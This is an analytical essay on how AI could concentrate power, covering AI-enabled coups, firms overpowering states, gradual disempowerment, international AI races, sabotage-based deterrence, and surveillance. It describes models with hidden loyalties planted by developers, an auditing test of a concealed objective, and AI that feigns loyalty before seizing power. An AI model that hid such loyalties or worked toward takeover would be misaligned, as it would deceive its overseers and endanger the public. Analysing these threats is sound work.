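AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution using it while working for someone else. Models that help to build their successors might pass the loyalty on. Davidson and colleagues consider the head of an AI company best placed to plant such a loyalty, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees see how it makes a new model. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing. Whether it stays difficult depends partly on how much auditors can see. When researchers planted a hidden objective in a model in a test, the teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

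Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues expect that by 2030 the biggest company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion people. AI can also work around the clock, nearly five times as many hours a year as the average American, which raises the range to 5 million to 50 billion workers. By comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

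The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, and the assumption about efficiency could be wrong in either direction, so we can conclude little more from the estimate than that the workforce might be huge. But even 5 million expert workers could help a handful of officials or executives win elections, find loopholes in a constitution or develop weapons, and would give them a great advantage if courts, journalists and rival politicians had nothing similar.

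A coup of this kind can happen without robots. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but in recent decades elected leaders have more often weakened the checks on their power one by one. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A president could use cheap, obedient AI officials to investigate every opponent's taxes, or to replace electoral commission staff who might refuse to falsify a count.

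### Machines that still need people

The most obvious objection is that no army can yet do without people. Someone has to load, launch and repair drones, and robots that could do this work barely exist. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 with mass production, but they accept that robots would first have to improve greatly.

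During the transition, each remaining person would have more power. If an automated brigade depended on a dozen technicians, they could stop it by refusing to cooperate. But a ruler could also watch a dozen people closely and pay them extremely well, which is impossible with a whole army.

The AI might also turn on its owner. Rulers have often looked for soldiers with no ties to the local population. Medieval Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys from distant regions and trained them as an elite force, the Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they soon ruled Egypt. Davidson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a leader stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, then loses power to it. A careful plotter ought to worry about this risk, but it would not protect the public.

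An AI system might also refuse to take part, as a human soldier might, but copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If a plot needs 50 people to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them obey is 0.5%. With 50 copies of a model that has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance is 90%. If the plot needed models from three unrelated developers, each with a 90% chance of obeying, the chance would fall to 73%.

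### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend using several developers for this reason, though they note that suppliers might all build on the same model. Their other proposals also aim to spread control.

| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One person commands too many machines | Several officials must approve important orders | Approval takes time, which an army at war may not have |
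| A model has a hidden loyalty | Independent auditors examine its training data and code | Companies want to protect their secrets |
| A few people have the best AI | Legislators, auditors and others get it too | Some abilities are dangerous to share |
| AI helps someone to break the law | Developers train it to refuse | The law may be unclear or may change |

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while taking control. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing a safeguard would also leave other powerful people worse off, and they might resist. The researchers believe that countermeasures could cut the risk to "very low levels" if work starts early enough.

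The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that Davidson and colleagues are too optimistic about at least one safeguard. They want AI companies to write limits on government use into their contracts, and point out that a government can't change such terms on its own. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and buy from a competitor that accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

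Training AI to follow the law has a different weakness. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies, and stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote. An AI official that followed the letter of the law might have kept working for the new dictatorship. But most of Germany's judges and civil servants did so too, so people are not a very reliable safeguard either.

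A military AI that could recognise and refuse an illegitimate order would need good political judgement and the freedom to disobey. Many people would be unwilling to give a weapon either. Such an AI would also give some control over the army to whoever wrote its instructions, quite possibly a private company. Requiring several human officials to approve an order avoids these problems, and anyone plotting to seize power would still have to persuade those officials.

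### Could a company take over by itself?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a company might not need a government's help to seize power. At the time, the leading developers were only a few months apart, but if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, a lead of that size could become an enormous difference in ability. Everyone else would then depend on the leader's AI to protect them from that same AI. The company could supply the government with systems that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, or keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

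Whether a government could respond in time depends mainly on how quickly AI would improve. In a forecast that *AI-Enabled Coups* cites, Davidson gives a 40% chance that the first four months after AI takes over AI research would bring as much progress as the previous three years. A government might hardly notice what was happening in four months. If the same progress took two years, officials could send in inspectors, find other suppliers or take the company over.

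A company also starts with much less power than the government. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. To build an army, a company would need factories, electricity and raw materials, all of which the government could cut off. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition lawsuits take years and that automated factories would have no workers to raise the alarm. But a new weapons industry would still be visible to satellites and tax inspectors, and a government that felt threatened could act without waiting for a competition lawsuit.

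Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and would have outside inspectors check this. Companies would also have to sell any model they use internally. Keeping several companies at a similar level would also stop one from dominating, but Cotra points out that a closer race would leave each less time to make its AI safe. One reader, Linch, replied that governments were much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, which would concentrate power in governments instead.

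### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens might also lose their influence gradually, without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that people control governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because governments and companies can't function without their work. The paper suggests that we tend to overlook this second kind of influence because we have never had to live without it.

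Charles I dissolved the English Parliament in 1629 and ruled without it for 11 years, raising money through old fees and duties that he claimed did not need its approval. In 1640 he had to summon Parliament again to pay for a war against the Scots. Governments today depend much more heavily on ordinary people's incomes. In 2024, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% from taxes on company profits.

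If AI did most of the work, the state could get most of its revenue from taxing companies or running its own AI, instead of from taxing workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little reason to ensure its citizens were represented. A country that insisted on keeping people in important jobs might fall behind one that did not, so even leaders who disliked the change would feel pressure to accept it. As companies grew richer, they could also spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop.

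Living standards might rise even as people's share of economic power shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford basic necessities.

Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, has described how the milder version might look in politics. In the scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins. Voters are getting rich and don't object, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. Qureshi, who interviewed her in December 2025, writes that Hadshar wants several branches of government to have the best AI and people to have better AI tools for understanding what is going on.

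In Hadshar's scenario a few people end up in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems will make most of the decisions. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* calls the latter outcome a power shift, because power could remain spread among many actors, though none would be human. Citizens would lose their influence in both cases, but replacing the few people in charge would help only in the first.

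Pensioners are a counterexample to a simple version of this argument. Most of them no longer work, and they cost the state a lot of money, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But a government that stopped holding elections would still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and many of them have parents who draw pensions. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would protect the vote if the government needed nobody's cooperation.

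### What oil states suggest

Several writers compare a state funded by AI with one funded by oil. *Extreme power concentration* predicts that many countries will become more like "rentier states", which get their income from a resource rather than from taxing their citizens, and which mostly have poor political records. The comparison is useful because it can be checked against decades of evidence on how oil affects government budgets.

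The statistical evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to have this effect. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies, but only since governments took over their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal whether governments or companies collect the money. AI revenue now goes mainly to private companies. A government that owned the leading AI developer, or depended on taxes from two or three such companies, would be in a position closer to that of the oil states.

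Institutions that predate the money also seem to matter. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It still taxes its citizens heavily, and it saves much of the oil revenue in a public fund. This is encouraging for today's democracies, although oil did not make Norway's workers, soldiers and officials unnecessary.

Oil wealth has not freed rulers from depending on workers, soldiers and the wider public. In late 1978, striking workers cut Iran's oil production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. Early the next year the army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy fell. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised roughly $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits, evidently because he still feared his subjects' anger even though he did not need their taxes.

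The smaller Gulf monarchies come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because foreigners do much of the work there. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population. They receive generous benefits and have very little say in how their country is run. Bahrain has gone further by recruiting many of its police and soldiers from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. When much of the country's Shia majority joined protests in 2011, these forces helped to crush them, along with troops from Saudi Arabia and police from the Emirates, and the ruling family is still in power.

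The oil states therefore suggest that rulers seem safest from the public when they have their own money and can also do without the public's labour and soldiers. This is a narrower claim than that money alone makes rulers ignore their people. AI could provide the money, labour and soldiers at once. The Gulf examples also suggest that a government might treat powerless citizens well, at least while it is rich and they are few. Migrant workers in the same countries, who have even less power and much less money, have often fared far worse.

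### The estimates of November 2026

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

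More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders total only about 8%. nonplus rates them lower mainly because domestic authorities could notice that a company was becoming a threat and step in.

To get these numbers, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the resulting ranges are wide. Breaking a question into steps can expose a bad assumption, but it can also magnify small errors. If a takeover needs four things to happen and each is given a 40% chance, the chance of a takeover is 2.6%. At 50% each it is 6.3%, and at 60% it is 13%. Few people could confidently say whether a future president has a 40% or a 60% chance of persuading a company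 to help.

The forecast can't be checked against past cases, because nobody has ever controlled the world's future. *Extreme power concentration* gives a rough guess that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full time, several of them at Forethought. A similar estimate from one of these people would be weak confirmation, because they have read and influenced one another.

The 23% also applies only if the assumptions hold. Someone who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 60% chance of being reliably controlled if it did, would multiply all three figures to get an overall probability of about 11%. That figure excludes worlds in which AI escapes human control or power passes gradually to AI systems. The limit of 25 people is somewhat arbitrary. It would include the 24-member Politburo that the Chinese Communist Party chose in 2022 but exclude an elite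 of 200 that could be just as hard to remove.

The ranking of the routes is more credible than the percentages. Governments already command armies, collect taxes and make law, while a company would have to acquire these powers or take them by force. In early 2026, the US government ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic, and the company could only sue. Cotra's argument about a sudden lead is the best reason to think 8% is too low, because a government can stop a company only if it notices in time.

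If heads of government are the greater danger, some safeguards could target the wrong people. Davidson and colleagues want governments to supervise AI companies more closely, which would make it harder for a chief executive to build up power in secret. But if the supervisors answer only to the president, it could also make it easier for the president and a company to work together. A president would find it harder to use supervisors in this way if they also reported to the legislature and the courts.

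## One country gaining a lead that others cannot answer

A government that escapes control at home is most dangerous to its own people. A country with far better AI than any other could also dominate foreign states, including democracies whose citizens watch their own rulers closely. It might conquer them, or leave their governments in place but make the important decisions itself.

For one country to gain a lead that others cannot answer, AI would have to speed up that country's AI research, and its lead would have to grow faster than rivals could close it. Its government would then have to turn the lead into military, cyber or economic power.

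### How a six-month lead could grow

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known account of this danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". Even if it made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would happen in a year.

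AI already helps with AI research. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it was writing much of Anthropic's code, and that within a year or two it might build its own successor without human help. But research involves more than writing code, and developers still have to test new ideas in experiments that use scarce chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance of technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years. There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but the survey records opinions about something nobody has seen, and there is very little evidence that AI could sustain a tenfold acceleration.

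Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get far ahead, since China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply, as Cotra does about rival companies, that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If China reaches every stage six months after the United States, then at a steady pace it is half a year's progress behind. But if American research became ten times faster, the United States would make five years' progress, at the old pace, in the six months before Chinese research sped up too. If China then accelerated just as much, it would still be six months behind, but its forces would face technology five years ahead of their own, by the old pace. The gap would shrink again if the acceleration faded.

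Rivals could also catch up by theft. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. An article in Lawfare argues that new weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and that AI will spread even faster, so a temporary lead is worth little. RAND, an American research organisation, adds that a country that loses the initial race could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes. These arguments fit the leads countries have had so far. They are weaker in the case of recursive self-improvement, because a stolen model would soon be out of date and a thief with few chips could run few copies of it.

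### Chips in China and the United States

The United States is far ahead in computing power. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028. In total, Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). American export controls are a large part of the reason. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic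 supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Comparing the two sites exaggerates China's weakness, because Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Those figures measure electricity, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than American ones. China's models are also much closer to America's than its chips are, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking results showed. But foreign governments could cut off rented computing in a crisis, when China would need it most.

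### From a lead to dominance

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its rivals without overcoming their nuclear weapons, perhaps by using a cyberweapon to destroy their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome their nuclear weapons, for example by locating their submarines or shooting down every missile.

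No country has achieved either with AI. Drones have provided a much smaller advantage, such as the one that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The political scientist James Fearon gives this example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He stresses that turning an idea into a usable weapon takes a long time, because a country has to build factories, settle arguments inside the military and train people to use the new equipment.

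These delays make a six-month lead much less useful. A country that invented a perfect submarine detector might need years to install enough of them, and by then its rival could have learned to defeat it. Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Cyber attackers and defenders may be fairly evenly matched, but Amodei thinks defenders would still lose to a country with much better AI.

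Economic dominance would take longer but would not require a war. If AI agents can do most work, a country with more chips has, in effect, more workers. Its companies could undersell foreign ones in almost every industry, and smaller countries might have little left to sell except land and raw materials.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any great power that saw a rival approaching dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded, and that because every government knows this, none should dare to seek dominance. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Their strategy also covers keeping AI from terrorists, but deterrence is its central idea.

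A government would begin by spying on the rival's developers. It might then bribe an employee to corrupt the training data, or hack the system so that chips kept failing. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might not realise anyone had interfered. More open attacks would hit the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, the government could fire missiles at the building or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

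Defending data centres against sabotage would be difficult. Burying a large one could make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and an insider could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that the great powers are already able to sabotage one another's AI projects, whether or not they recognise it.

They want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance what they would attack and how. They also propose building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that sites that only run chatbots are not bombed. They would discourage governments from fortifying the sites. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because each felt safer if the other remained vulnerable.

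### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney find that the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
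| Aim of the response | To punish the attacker | To stop the project before it succeeds |
| Can the other side see the provocation? | Usually, within minutes | Perhaps not, since it may look like ordinary research |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Uncertain, since the project could restart elsewhere |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences but deny that they matter. Sabotage stops a project in advance, so it needs no weapons that survive a first strike. A developer that expects sabotage may also be deterred without knowing which country would carry it out.

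*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations mathematically. *V* is what a country gains by winning, *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy. Attacking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, so more destructive retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. With a cost of 10, damage of 1,000 and a 90% chance of success, the gain must exceed about 122. With a 50% chance, it must exceed 1,020.

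In the paper's model of an AI race, the disaster term, *D*, does not affect a country's decision to race. A country that holds back is just as exposed to a disaster caused by its rival's AI, so fear of disaster gives it no reason to wait. The model may be too pessimistic, because a rival under less pressure might take more care. The threat of sabotage is meant to give countries a reason to wait, since waiting lets them avoid being sabotaged.

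### Detection, timing and escalation

Sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can tell how advanced it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was about to pull ahead. They might also miss a better algorithm, as American officials did before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite pictures and its cooling equipment, but these don't show what research runs on the hardware. Spying on that research could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who can monitor a project can also steal it.

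Governments may also have too little time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years by most projections, and that governments could agree to stop at an earlier stage. Several months would probably be enough to launch a cyberattack prepared in advance, but hardly enough for spies to confirm what was happening and diplomats to negotiate. A government that feared acting too late would have a reason to attack on weak evidence.

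Even with good evidence, a rival might hesitate to sabotage an American project. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so sabotage could be extremely risky. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. The United States and the Soviet Union did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, but the missiles there already existed and American planes had photographed them.

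Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. No country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what it would do in return. They also point to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for attacking first. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but the programme recovered.

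They reply more broadly that the race itself creates these dangers and that clear rules would reduce them. This is partly right, since governments will spy on one another's AI projects whatever strategists recommend. But a policy of sabotage also gives each side more reason to hide its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving missiles as the only way to carry out the threat. For the policy to work, leaders must fear superintelligence enough to risk a war over it but stay calm enough not to attack early.

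*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience conflicts directly with the advice to leave data centres exposed. If rivals fear a runaway lead more than they fear sabotage, a well-protected project could provoke them to attack it.

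### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these problems. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help prevent the kind of mistake that AI Frontiers describes. If a model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could at least explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

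Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this promise.

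Neither meeting produced public limits on AI research or a way to inspect data centres. Bessent's version of the agreement would not prevent a country from using AI to gain an overwhelming lead, because the country could do so while a person still approved every missile launch.

### Would nuclear weapons protect weaker states?

A country that fell far behind in AI might still rely on nuclear weapons to prevent conquest. Amodei is not confident that this would work, because powerful AI might locate and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) likewise argues that a large lead could let a country disarm an enemy in one strike.

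Some of Amodei's reasons apply even if the defender's nuclear weapons remain safe. A foreign power might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no single moment when a nuclear response would make sense. It might also send a drone swarm and bet that the defender would surrender rather than start a nuclear war.

Fearon answers with the example of North Korea. It has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it, because North Korea might destroy a city in return. To disarm a well-prepared enemy, an attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at almost the same time. That involves thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and choose its moves by flipping coins so that no AI can predict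 them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone smuggling a bomb in by boat.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing what superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. But Fearon has the stronger case on a sudden disarming strike, because his argument applies even to a very clever attacker. Such an attacker would still need physical equipment that worked perfectly the first time, and a clever adviser might well recommend against trying.

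His remedies are less comforting. A government that doubted its missiles could get through might hide bombs in an enemy's ports, where thieves could find them or an accident could set them off. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so they might strike first for fear of losing a nuclear deterrent that was in fact secure.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The rest depend on allies or hope that nobody wants to invade, and Fearon's reasoning gives them a good argument for building a bomb. But a bomb would not help much against the gradual loss of control that Amodei describes. Fearon himself expects AI to make it easier to spread distrust and undermine governments from within.

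### A balance of power with repression inside each country

Amodei warns that even if deterrence works and several countries have equally good AI, the world could divide into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No bloc could conquer another, but each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with.

The Cold War offers a partial precedent. When Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, the United States did not intervene, partly because doing so risked war with another nuclear power. The nuclear balance protected the Soviet government as well as others. An agreement to sabotage dangerous AI projects would have the same weakness. It would target research that threatened foreign governments, and a system that a government used to watch its own citizens might not threaten other countries.

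### States that rent their AI from abroad

Most countries will never compete for the lead, and many will rent their AI from a foreign company. Their governments will still pass laws and command the police, but if the tax office, the hospitals and the army all run on a model in another country, the model's owner can shut them down, and that country's government can order it to. The US has already used this kind of power, in the order that barred foreign nationals from Mythos.

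Ukraine experienced something similar in March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it in the middle of a war. The United States resumed sharing about a week later, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Ukraine remained legally independent and its army kept fighting, but the interruption showed how much influence a supplier can gain over a decision as important as whether to stop a war. A supplier of AI might also be able to read a government's confidential requests or quietly change the advice its officials receive.

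An open-weight model removes some of these dangers, but a government still needs chips to run it. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide, which leaves buyers more dependent on American suppliers for now. Seizing a foreign company's data centre would not help a government for long. As Amodei notes, the government could run existing models but not develop better ones, and it would lose access to the company's next model.

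A country that depends on a stronger one does not always have to obey it. Iceland has no army and relied on the United States for its defence throughout the Cold War, yet in the 1970s it won a fishing dispute with Britain, partly by threatening to close an American air base that NATO needed. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, so Taiwan and the Netherlands both have something that AI powers want. A country with nothing comparable could still use suppliers from several rival countries and keep enough trained staff to run essential services if one of them cut it off. These precautions would protect its independence only while it had more than one supplier to choose from, and a runaway lead would remove that choice.

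## Restricting access to powerful AI and the risk of centralising power

A government can try to keep the most capable AI away from hackers, terrorists and militias. Somebody then has to decide who may use it, watch for unauthorised use, and stop it. A ruler could turn any of these powers against critics and rivals, so restricting access to prevent proliferation can also centralise power.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

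The best-known case for accepting such powers is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. People have so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

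The main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imaginary history, a ban on nuclear physics would fail because students shut out of the field would wonder why, and some would work it out. Governments could seize batteries and glass, but people would hide some. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and police might execute people on the spot for owning banned materials.

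The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. In the present condition, states cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. There are also a few people, among billions, who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

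Milder remedies work against only some black balls. Scientists can keep a discovery secret, but others will repeat it. Governments can restrict rare materials such as plutonium, but not common ones such as glass. Prison deters most people, but Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter, which today would mean over 8,000 people. A general solution would therefore need police who could intercept almost anyone preparing an attack, and a global authority that could force every country to have such police. A state that refused because it valued privacy would endanger all the others, as a failed state does when it shelters pirates.

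Bostrom imagines this policing as a system in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they come in. If the wearer does something suspicious, an official watches the video and can send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP, and it might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

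Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not recommend the system. He accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never let anyone try an alternative. But he says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and this is a serious gap in his argument. People who cannot meet or talk unobserved would find it very hard to organise against their rulers, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, that ability to organise is what makes a strong state safe to live under. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

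AI has not produced a black ball yet. Biological weapons are the nearest candidate, but the trial of mid-2025 models found that they gave novices little help. Narrower measures might also be enough, in which case there would be no need to watch everybody. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. These companies could also screen their orders.

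### Surveillance as a response to attacks

Governments might build something like Bostrom's system before they have proof that they need it. In an essay in The New Atlantis, Sims predicts that drones will weaken many states and that the stronger ones will respond by monitoring civilian life. They would keep a file on everyone inside their borders and use algorithms to scan people's messages and reading habits for signs of discontent, so that the police could act before anyone committed a crime.

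Sims agrees with liberals that this would be a police state. But he points out that Hobbes, one of the founders of liberal thought, believed that people have rights only where a government is strong enough to protect them. He argues that supporters of democracy should not instinctively reject a more coercive state and would do better to influence what it becomes. He is not sure that its subjects would be better off than people in the lawless areas outside.

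China's treatment of the Uyghurs fits the prediction. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, and in May a bombing killed 39 at a market in Xinjiang's capital. The day after the bombing, the government announced a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism, and mass internment in Xinjiang followed within a few years. The terrorism was real, and it gave officials a justification for controlling a whole population.

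Other governments have reacted differently. After September 2001 the United States secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but Congress ended the programme in 2015. When a far-right terrorist killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, the prime minister promised more democracy and openness. These examples suggest that a country's institutions affect its response at least as much as the attack does. However, one man carried out the Norwegian attacks in a single day, and a country that suffered such attacks every month might well respond differently.

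### Five holders or 500

Restricting access to dangerous AI systems is attractive because the chance of misuse rises with the number of holders. If each holder has a 1% chance of misusing its system in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misuse that year is 4.9% with five holders (1 − 0.99⁵) and 99.3% with 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

The advantage shrinks with time. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one of the five holders misuses the system reaches about 92%, and even a single holder has a 39% chance of doing so. Restricting access to a small group therefore mostly delays misuse, unless something else makes the holders trustworthy.

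The risk also depends on who the holders are. If background checks cut each holder's yearly chance of misuse from 1% to 0.01%, 500 holders would be no more dangerous than the original five.

The calculation's biggest omission is how much harm each misuse does. If 500 organisations have the same AI and one of them attacks, the other 499 can use theirs to repair software, design a vaccine or expose a plot, whereas if only one organisation has it, nobody else can use it to respond. With 500 holders we would expect five misuses a year, and with five holders one every 20 years. Restricting access to five holders therefore reduces the total expected harm only if a misuse by one of the five does less than 100 times as much damage as a misuse by one of the 500.

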